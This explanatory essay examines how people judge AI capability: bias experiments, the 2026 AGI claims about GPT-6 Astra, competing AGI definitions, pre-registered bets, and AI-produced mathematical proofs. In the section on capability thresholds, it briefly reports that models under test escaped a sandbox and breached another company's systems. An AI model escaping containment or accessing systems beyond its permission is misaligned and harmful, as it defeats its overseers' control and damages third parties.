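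Much else may have changed in those forums at the same time, including who was posting, so this can't show that AI was the cause. A preregistered experiment provides better evidence. Some participants judged an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one, while others judged only human-made sculptures. Those who had seen the AI-made sculpture put more weight, when judging the human-made one, on criteria that apply less to AI.

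Of the experiments, this one probably comes closest to the behaviour people complain about, because the criteria changed after people saw what a machine could make. But the participants applied the new criteria to a person's sculpture, and they may have had good reasons for the change.

### Explanations that don't need threat

One such reason is that AI has made some signs of human effort unreliable. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* argues that viewers judge art partly by working out how somebody made it, using cues such as effort, intention and scarcity. A finely detailed drawing of a cathedral used to show that someone had spent days on it, but now someone may have made it just by typing a sentence. A viewer who wants to know how much care an artist took should rely less on detail and more on whatever remains hard to fake. Researchers reason the same way when they replace a test once they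 know about a shortcut.

People may also care about where a work came from for its own sake. *Humans versus AI* suggests that they value the human experience behind art. Similarly, someone might treasure a friend's letter but lose interest on learning that a program wrote it, because they had valued it partly for the friend's feelings.

A series of experiments on creative writing supports an explanation of this kind. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that an AI label consistently lowered ratings over about two years of data collection, and that perceived inauthenticity explained the drop. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) adds moral disgust as another cause. Someone might feel disgust because they believe developers used artists' work without permission, a reason unrelated to whether humans are special.

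Simple contrast is another possible explanation. People tend to describe something by what distinguishes it from whatever they have just been thinking about. Someone who has just read about AI may think of love and humour as human for this reason alone, and an article about trees doesn't prompt the same comparison. An article about chimpanzees would be a useful extra control, because chimpanzees hardly threaten anyone's sense of being special. If its readers rated language and logic as more essential to being human, contrast would be enough to explain the pattern.

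Some results fit this explanation. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that the bias against AI art was weaker when people weren't comparing it directly with human art. Wang and Peng found that people with more experience of AI identified more strongly with humankind, even after controlling for how threatening they found AI. Their studies are correlational, so they can't show that experience of AI strengthens this identification. If it does, a comparable group may have this effect just by existing, without threatening anyone.

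In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill found that machines with social and emotional abilities led people to see a humanlike mind in them, and that people then saw actual humans as less human. Threat explains this poorly, because if people defended their distinctiveness whenever a machine seemed close to human, the most humanlike machines should have provoked the strongest defence.

PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* reports that the effect reversed in one of the experiments when the researchers also gave the robot superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision. A robot much like us makes people and robots seem alike, but this reversal looks like contrast, where a very different robot makes the differences stand out.

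### Judging the logic of AI writing

Most of these experiments are about art or humanity, but *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied an ability that people associate with intelligence. Participants rated the logical argument in two texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. Nobody told them which was which, but at least 90% guessed correctly.

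In the first part of the study, 70 of the 129 participants gave the AI's text the lower mark and 33 gave it the higher one. Those who marked it lower tended to say that AI writing is weak in logic and depth, while those who marked it higher tended to praise the logical structure of AI writing. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing views of AI influenced their marks.

Participants gave their views on AI writing in the same session as their marks, so their judgment of the texts could easily have influenced those views, rather than the reverse. Someone who had just read a poorly argued text by an AI might well say that AI argues poorly. Some of the low marks were deserved, since the AI had invented the studies it cited, and participants who complained of missing evidence were right. With only one pair of texts, the researchers couldn't separate prejudice from accurate reading. They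 could have done so by giving the same text to two groups and telling only one of them that an AI had written it.

One result does suggest a double standard. Participants who had been taught logical reasoning beforehand gave the human's text 3.78 on average, while the others gave it 4.20. Both groups rated the AI's text about the same (3.46 and 3.56). Participants without the instruction may have been too generous to the human, which would fit either a preference for human work or a preference for the text's livelier style.

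### Results in the other direction

If people defend whatever they consider most human, AI should face the most resistance in matters of love and friendship. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) tested this with relationship advice. The researchers expected people to see less quality and empathy in advice labeled as AI-written. In their first experiment, the label did not have this effect. People preferred the AI's advice even when the researchers labeled it as human or labeled a person's advice as AI-written.

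Perhaps people judge advice mainly by whether it helps and art partly by who made it. A general wish to protect human uniqueness can't alone explain the difference, since relationships and love are on Santoro and Monin's list of distinctively human attributes.

*Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) analysed two large collections of text and found evidence, which it calls suggestive but not conclusive, that people increasingly describe AI as creative. Some of the change may be loose talk or marketing. The paper argues for a definition of creativity that doesn't require intention, partly because generative AI has challenged that requirement. Loosening the definition in this way also changes a criterion after seeing what machines can do, so it needs an argument as much as tightening it would.

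### What nobody has shown about experts

No study has shown that experts reclassify tasks because they feel threatened. Most participants in the experiments were members of the public, who gave quick ratings of art, writing or human nature. None of the experiments compared what the same AI researchers said a benchmark measured before and after a machine passed it.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed researchers and found that different groups largely agreed on the criteria for intelligence, and that most respondents didn't consider current systems intelligent. Their agreement is mild evidence against the idea that each critic makes up a standard to suit the occasion. But a single survey can't show whether the shared standard had recently changed, and this one didn't test threat as a motive.

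A better study would describe a new benchmark to a group of experts, tell half of them that a machine had passed it, and ask everyone how well the benchmark measures reasoning. If those told about the pass gave lower ratings, that would show the AI effect is real among experts. It wouldn't show that they felt threatened, because a machine's pass is also evidence about the test, just as Deep Blue taught Hofstadter something true about chess. To test whether threat lowered the ratings, the researchers would have to reduce it while keeping the evidence the same, and see whether the ratings recovered.

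Even a well-established effect on groups is weak evidence about one person. Xu and colleagues found a gap of 0.59 standard deviations between people who had read about capable robots and people who had read about primitive ones. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a random person from the first group would give agency a higher rating than a random person from the second about a third of the time. So someone who cites the experiment to explain why a particular critic dismissed a particular result is guessing.

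### Using a motive without arguing from it

Even if somebody showed that a critic felt threatened, the critic's argument would be just as good. For example, the experiment in which Elazar and colleagues deleted the nouns from Winograd sentences would be equally informative whether they hated or loved language models.

Having a motive doesn't make someone's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the argument, including how they chose their evidence. People who want a particular answer often select evidence that suits it without saying anything false. If a critic with a reputation to protect publishes ten failures, it makes sense to ask how many prompts they tried. If a company that would profit from announcing AGI publishes a high score, it makes sense to ask which other tests it ran.

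Motives matter more when people have only the speaker's word to go on. An expert may say "I've read the output and it isn't real reasoning" without giving an example. If the expert would have said this whatever the machine had produced, the verdict shouldn't change anyone's belief. Once the expert points to a particular step where the reasoning fails, other people can check that step themselves.

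## Checking claims that general intelligence has arrived, and fixing criteria in advance

People who announce that machines have reached general intelligence, like critics who deny it, often ask others to take their word for it. Both should be asked what they said beforehand would count, which tests the machine took, and how far the results support their claim. In September 2026, two of the industry's best-known executives announced AGI within three days of each other without giving a definition or a test.

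### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), Brockman, the company's president, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Fried (2026) quoted in the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

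His other remarks were vaguer. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft had required a panel of experts to verify any announcement of AGI. Brockman told reporters that the term no longer had any contractual effect, so less depended on whether he was right.

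Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, distinguishes the claim that OpenAI measured AGI and Astra passed from the claim that the AGI era has begun. The second is a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from phones that lacked most of today's features. It may turn out to be true, but no test of Astra could have counted against it, because the era could still begin with the next model if Astra fell short. Brockman's remark about most people's threshold for AGI is easier to check. A pollster could ask people before the next release what a machine would have to do to qualify as AGI, then ask them afterward whether the new model had done it.

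On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that the 400,000 chips Huang mentioned in the same post were sales Nvidia had yet to book.

Huang had made the same announcement in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in March he defined AGI on a podcast as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but that he didn't mention this criterion in September. An analyst told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this was "a hypothetical" until a person with a model, or an agent alone, had done it. So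 the only criterion Huang had given was still unmet when he made the second announcement.

According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang called the milestone senseless on an earnings call eleven days before his post. He also said on the call that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, but an intelligence that has arrived only for certain tasks isn't general.

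Both men's companies gain if customers and investors believe them, so it matters what they gave other people to check. Huang offered only the number of chips. Brockman did a little better in a later interview. IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that he based his claim on Astra's ability to work alone for long periods and to operate a computer, both of which other people can test.

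Investors' reactions don't settle whether general intelligence has arrived either. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first day of trading after Huang's post, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things, and that real interest rates would be a better sign because they should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. But real rates would show whether investors expect faster growth, and machines could have general intelligence for some time before investors noticed or the economy changed.

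### The tests Astra had taken

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, looked for the evidence that the two executives hadn't given. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. (It also attributes a sentence of Brockman's, "For me personally, I do think we're there", to the Stratechery interview, where it doesn't appear.)

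Astra had taken some of these tests. Besides its success on ARC-AGI-3, it had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. It had scored between 41% and 60% on three other benchmarks for AI agents. The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain.

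The society's survey also covers tests that need a robot, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. According to the survey, some proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated on Astra. Astra may have abilities that nobody has tested, so these gaps don't show that it isn't AGI, but anyone who said it was AGI was guessing about part of the answer.

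The comparison also separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra's part was to formalise and verify it. Anyone who cites the proof as a sign that Astra is AGI makes the composite sceptic's mistake in reverse, by treating the best results of several systems as the work of one.

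Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is "general". He is probably right. Several tests with an agreed pass mark could be used instead, but people would have to agree which abilities the tests should cover, and at present they don't.

### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI's charter sets a standard of high autonomy and better-than-human performance at most work of economic value. IT之家 breaks this into two conditions: the system has to complete fairly whole pieces of work by itself, and it has to do better than people across most of the economy. Brockman's examples concern the first condition. The obvious evidence for the second would have been GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of valuable real-world work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports that the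 launch materials left it out. It is odd to announce AGI without the result closest to OpenAI's own definition, though the company may have had an innocent reason. Even an excellent score would cover only the tasks in the benchmark.

Constantin and The Next Web both say that OpenAI defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". The Next Web attributes this definition to OpenAI's charter, but the charter defines AGI differently. A model could meet one definition and not the other. For example, it could be smarter than most people in conversation but worse at most jobs, because jobs also involve remembering last month's decisions, dealing with colleagues and sometimes doing physical work.

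Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, separately rates how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them, rather than giving a single yes or no. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains, the framework put the language models of the time at its lowest AGI level, "Emerging AGI". The next level, "Competent AGI", is closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and requires a system to match at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Astra could well be at that level, but deciding would require comparing it with skilled adults across many occupations, which the launch results didn't do.

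Using another definition of AGI, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that it had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's reasoning in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. According to him, predicting the next word is nominally a narrow task, but doing it well requires grammar and extensive knowledge of the world, and a model that can do it will respond to an open-ended range of requests. He accepts that people are different, since someone who loses language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

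The table applies each definition to Astra as it stood in September 2026.

| Definition of AGI | What it measures | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Range of tasks, however well done | Yes, as were the models of 2023 |
| DeepMind's levels, 2023 | Range, and skill compared with adults | At least "Emerging"; "Competent" is plausible but not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomy and performance in paid work | Not shown |
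| Huang, March 2026 | Creating a $1 billion company | Not shown |
| Marcus and 32 co-authors, 2025 | Matching a well-educated adult's range of mental abilities | Needs testing, especially long-term memory |

Astra is the same system in every row. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* did a similar exercise before Astra existed, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, those based on learning efficiency, a psychological profile or a ladder of capabilities didn't, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person scored all the definitions, so another reader might score some differently, but the general point that the answer depends on the definition doesn't rely on the exact scores.

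In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) conclude, more cynically, that definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever proposes them. One of their examples is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. This criterion is much clearer than the charter, but it has no construct validity because it measures profit instead of general intelligence. A narrow program that was very good at trading shares could pass, while a general intelligence that its makers gave away would fail.

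Their accusation fits OpenAI's charter less well. The charter set a demanding standard for the company, and Brockman would have found it inconvenient to be held to that standard in September.

### How the term drifted both ways

The researchers who took up the term AGI wanted to distinguish the machines they hoped to build from narrow programs such as chess engines. Musser describes them as a small group that kept working on "real thinking machines" during the AI winter of the 1990s, when colleagues thought the idea was crazy. They expected machines to pass the human level eventually but saw nothing special about that level, which Ben Goertzel, one of the group, calls "an arbitrary point".

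The meaning of AGI has since moved in two directions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig applied the term to existing models, which made AGI easier to reach or, in their view, recognised that machines had already reached it. Many other people began using it for what researchers call superintelligence, or even for consciousness. OpenAI's charter is part of this shift towards a higher standard, since a system that only equalled people at most work wouldn't meet its definition. Agüera y Arcas objects that generality and level of ability are separate, since the first large language models were general but not very good.

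These drifts make it easy to move the goalposts without noticing. A supporter can point to the breadth of today's models and then talk as if they also had the abilities of a superintelligence. A critic can answer a claim about breadth by naming something only a genius could do. Goertzel himself told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is a strange objection to a machine that is supposed to be at human level. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, says a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. That objection is about how efficiently models learn, and it applies however well they perform.

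### Marcus and the ten tasks

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The first criticism is plainly true. Marcus had already asked on launch day whether Astra could do any of the ten tasks in a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher.

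Seven of the tasks are things that some competent people do for work or pleasure:

- follow a new film, including when to laugh
- understand a new novel equally well
- write short biographies without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description
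- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries.

If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If both men care only about the expected sum, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks AI has more than about a 91% chance of succeeding (20,000/22,000). Marcus only needs to think the chance of failure is above about 9%. We can therefore infer from the stakes that Brundage was very confident, but not how confident Marcus was.

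Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the 2025 definition, which is based on a well-educated adult, then answered Huang with ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. He did not invent the tasks in response to Astra, since they come from a bet that is older than both the model and the definition. But Forrester is right that the two standards differ. A machine must do eight of the ten tasks to pass, and only seven are ordinary, so it would have to do at least one of the three prize-worthy ones, and very few well-educated adults could pass.

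Whether this is unfair depends on how people use the list. The AGI Society says that Marcus and Brundage proposed eight successes as strong evidence of generality, so passing is close to a sufficient condition and failing proves very little. Roytburg uses the list to spell out what a well-educated adult can do, though few such adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and quotes Halperin saying that by that standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". That treats passing as a necessary condition, which almost no one alive would meet.

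Marcus wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. He may have been too strict about two of them. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games efficiently, though these are much simpler than most commercial games, and it formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, though the bet asks for arbitrary proofs. The panel has until the end of 2027 to decide, and having one is useful because it prevents Marcus from settling the matter by himself.

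### Kapor and Kurzweil on the Turing test

An older bet shows how much the conditions matter. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. If they had agreed on nothing more, they would probably be arguing now, because newspapers have been reporting since 2025 that language models passed the Turing test.

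Kurzweil and Kapor set the rules of their bet in advance. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as good as that of two of the three people. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's games doesn't win Kurzweil the bet, because those games lasted only five or fifteen minutes. Since the two-hour rule already existed, nobody can accuse Kapor of inventing it to dismiss the result.

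One weakness of the rules is that they use only three judges. If each judge had an even chance of calling a computer human, it would convince at least two of them half the time. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but a larger panel would have been better. The committee's choice of judges could also affect the result, because experienced interrogators might catch a machine that ordinary people wouldn't. Still, anyone can read the rules and argue about these weaknesses before the result is in, which is the best time to do it.

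### Writing a criterion that will hold

Suppose an accountancy firm wants to know whether AI can do the work of its junior staff. Its partners can agree on a test in which a model prepares the year-end accounts of twenty small businesses from their actual records, and passes if at least eighteen sets contain no serious error. "When AI can really do accounting" is no use as a criterion, because a partner who likes AI and one who doesn't will never agree on whether it has happened.

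They should call this the year-end accounts test. A name like "Professional Reasoning Benchmark" would overstate what twenty sets of accounts can show, and the sceptical partner would be tempted to dismiss a pass by attacking the name.

Next they should write down what each result would mean. A pass might mean that the firm will let the model prepare first drafts for small clients. It wouldn't mean that the model can advise a client in trouble, but the sceptic has to agree now that it would mean something. A failure might mean that the firm waits a year and tries again. If the enthusiast already expects to blame a failure on bad instructions, they should improve the instructions now. If a partner can't name any result that would change their mind, that is also useful for the others to know.

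The conditions need the most detail. The partners should say whether one model has to do everything or several can share the work, what software it can use, how much it can spend, and whether anyone can help it. The records should be ones it can't have seen in training. A few juniors should do the same twenty sets under the same conditions, since the pass mark may be too high for them too. The partners should also set the number of attempts, because a model with a one in four chance of passing by luck has about a 76% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries.

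Somebody other than the two partners should judge, ideally several outside accountants who don't know which sets came from the model. The partners also need a rule for settling disagreements about what counts as a serious error, and a deadline for the test so that the enthusiast can't put it off indefinitely.

Finally, the partners should keep the old criterion on record when they add a new one. Suppose the model passes, and they then realise that juniors spend half their time chasing clients for missing receipts. This is a real discovery about the job, like Patel's about knowledge work, and the partners should test it separately. The record should read "Year-end accounts: passed in March 2027. Chasing missing records: not yet tested." If they replace the first test with the second, people will later remember only that the model has never passed the firm's test. Supporters lose old criteria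 too, as happened with the billion-dollar company in Huang's case.

None of this guarantees a good test, because the partners can fix every detail in advance and still choose tasks that have little to do with what juniors are for. But once the details are fixed, an outsider can criticise the choice of tasks without guessing what the partners meant.

### Thresholds that name a capability

The accounts test works partly because it doesn't mention intelligence. Governments and companies can also leave intelligence out of the criteria they use for more serious decisions. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Fried explains that a model reaches this level if it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing, then judged that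 it had reached this level and restricted its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI was judging its own model, but outsiders with access to Astra could check the rating. They could build a practice network with up-to-date defences, tell the model to break in, and count how often it succeeds without further help. Real incidents can also be evidence, and describing them doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Fried also mentions OpenAI's disclosure in July that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

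People can still argue about the wording of the threshold. If a model broke into a practice network that nobody was defending, a critic could reasonably say that the network wasn't "well-protected". But the critic could ask the testers to add defenders and rerun the test, and everyone would know what the new result meant, whereas no such test would have settled whether Huang was right.

Whether the model understands what it is doing also matters much less here. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies in a list, would not be intelligent however well it conversed. But a machine that broke into a hospital's network by looking up each step would do as much damage as one that had worked the steps out. The method still matters as evidence of whether the model could break into a different network, but more tests can check that.

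The rating is also more believable than the announcement of AGI because it had drawbacks for OpenAI. A company may enjoy the publicity of having a dangerously capable model, but the rating meant a delayed release and restricted access. Saying "Welcome to the AGI era" to a room of reporters had no such drawbacks.

### What each mistake costs

Someone who hears about Astra's "Critical" rating and replies that the model "isn't really intelligent" may be right, but that is no reason to put off securing their own systems. Defenders have limited time to use the strongest models before attackers get something similar, and Brockman conceded to Stratechery that they had already lost some of it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security work and used Astra to find serious flaws in its own systems.

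Declaring success too soon causes different harm. An employer who believes AGI has arrived may give a model work it can't yet do unsupervised. Halperin asked GPT-5.6, a model from before Astra, to move his old playlists between music services, and it succeeded, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". The same mistake is more harmful in government. Hanna and Bender complain that promises of AGI have encouraged politicians to expect that AI will solve homelessness, and to limit its regulation in the meantime. Premature announcements also make later ones less believable, so when a company has something dangerous to report, people may assume it is advertising again.

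Because the costs differ, the same belief can justify acting in one case and waiting in another. Suppose that securing the accountancy firm's network costs $50,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss from an AI-assisted attack. The work is worth paying for if the chance of such an attack is above 5%. Suppose also that replacing the juniors with a model would save $200,000 if the model is good enough, but lose $1 million in mistakes and lawsuits if it isn't. Replacing them is worthwhile only if the model has more than an 83% chance of being good enough. A partner who puts the chance of an attack at 10% and the chance that the model is good enough at 50% should secure the network and keep the juniors, and can make both decisions without deciding whether the model is AGI.

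## A full worked judgement on mathematics, 2025 to 2026

Mathematics leaves less room than accountancy for arguing about whether a machine has passed, because software can check a proof line by line. People argue instead about what a pass means. In sixteen months AI systems went from problems set for school pupils to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians and philosophers reacted with admiration, alarm and, in one case, denial that the machines had really solved anything.

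### From school problems to open ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives some of the world's best school-age mathematicians nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five, which was enough for a gold medal. Olympiad problems require ingenuity but no university mathematics, and the people who set them already know the answers.

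FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems, is closer to research. Problems in Tier 4, its hardest tier, can occupy a specialist for weeks, though they too have known answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026, according to OpenAI figures that the AGI Society repeats.

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled questions whose answers nobody knew.

| Made public in 2026 | Result | What it says |
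|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | In the standard equations of fluid flow, a smooth flow can break down |
| 26 October | Local smoothing (OpenAI) | Waves that focus sharply at one moment must be smoother on average over a stretch of time |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude) | The prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution |
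| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic, then OpenAI) | The steps needed to compute a table's "permanent" grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size |

The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, which students learn to compute quickly, but without the minus signs. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the better-known P versus NP problem, which is still open.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first result as a proof about the "forced" Navier–Stokes problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official description of the prize problem, written in 2000, allows such a force in a proof that the equations break down, so anyone who rejected the result because the forced problem sounds easier would be adding a condition afterwards.

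The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians can predict how common they should be on average. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the hypothesis limits how far the actual number of primes can differ from that prediction. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then", and all of these now hold without the "if".

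No single model has done all of this. The Navier–Stokes proof came from an OpenAI system stronger than Astra, and Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude.

### What people had said beforehand

Some well-informed people expected slower progress. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a machine winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at about 8%. He also said beforehand that he would take a win as significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would take several years to solve its research-level problems.

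A more sober assessment was still reasonable in June 2026, when Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model got six or seven out of ten questions right in First Proof, a test of how useful AI is for research mathematics. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result three months later. The article was right about June's models, but anyone who quoted it in December as a limit on AI would be badly out of date.

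Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, warned that month in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that AI labs are in "a competition to the death" and are using mathematics to attract investment. A company can want investors' money and also have a correct proof, so the autumn's proofs don't contradict him.

The mathematician David Bessis objected to proofs as a measure of mathematical ability. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he gives an example from his own work, which he calls Theorem 0.5. As soon as he thought of the statement, he knew it was true and would be straightforward to prove. The hard part was sensing that there ought to be "something like Theorem 0.5" and finding the concepts that made it easy to express.

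Bessis wrote this before the autumn's results, so he isn't changing his position if he says that machine proofs leave out the hardest part of such work. But the objection doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis well, because mathematicians had the exact statement for more than 160 years and the hard part was proving it. Bessis acknowledges that research isn't always like his example.

### Looking for a shortcut

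A machine could produce an impressive-looking proof without doing the mathematics. It could copy a proof from its training data, prove an easier statement and present it as the famous one, or exploit a bug in the checking software.

Claude could not have copied an accepted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had published one. The checks that followed Alpöge's announcement were meant to rule out the other two possibilities. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Yates says that by the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had announced that the proof passed. Other people ran it independently, using several checking programs in case one had a fault. The checks also confirmed that the code states the real Riemann hypothesis and not an altered version.

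Blind search isn't a plausible explanation either. Even with only two choices per line, a search for a proof of 17,000 lines, a thousandth of the length of Alpöge's, would face about 10⁵¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Something has to steer the search towards promising steps, and that takes the kind of judgement McCarthy found lacking in chess programs.

It is less clear how much credit the AI deserves. Alpöge is a professional mathematician, and he announced that he found the proof "working with Claude". The Navier–Stokes result also led to a dispute about how much people had contributed. The results therefore show what AI can do with experts involved, but we can't judge what it can do alone without knowing who supplied the ideas.

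Many reactions focused on the proof's length. Alpöge first said that it would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later admitted making it longer for fun. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspected that most of the material was unnecessary. Forshaw (2026) still gave the larger number on 4 December in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Even 60,000 pages is far more than anyone can read, but a length that the author inflated on purpose is poor evidence that the argument is beyond human understanding.

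### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026) gives the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and says that it grew out of a week of discussions among the signatories.

It begins by accepting that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but argues that AI companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The signatories say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies producing true-or-false verdicts faster and faster could damage the process by which mathematicians develop and pass on ideas. They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to cite other people's work.

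None of this denies that proving theorems takes intelligence, so it isn't the AI effect. The declaration even describes AI as able to conceive ideas, although it says these "AI-conceived ideas" would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians took them up.

One sentence in the declaration does suggest a change of mind. It says that solving a famous problem "has been a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". That makes solving one a sufficient test of insight, and the signatories stopped relying on this test soon after machines began to pass it. Their reason is plausible, because a machine might solve such problems without the new insights that people needed. Two of the Winograd challenge's creators had similarly assumed that a machine would need common sense to pass their test.

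Yet nobody has shown that solving a problem has failed as a sign of insight. Hardly anyone has understood the new proofs well enough to know whether they contain new methods. If mathematicians work through the Riemann proof and find a new method, solving the problem will have been a sign of insight, and the declaration's old standard will have held in its first hard case.

### Thurston's standard

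The idea that mathematics aims at understanding is much older than language models. The geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, defended it in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He argued that mathematicians have no "production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs" to meet, and that they succeed if their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics.

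He had already applied this standard to a computer-assisted proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a huge computer calculation to check the cases. The proof was controversial. Thurston thought this was because people who knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand why, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

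His essay also helps explain what a Lean file leaves out. He lists ways of thinking about a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, a speed, and what you see when you look at a curve through a stronger and stronger microscope. A student who knows several of these can do more than one who knows only the formal definition, but a computer can check the definition without the pictures. He says the differences between these ways of thinking begin to disappear once somebody translates them into precise formal language.

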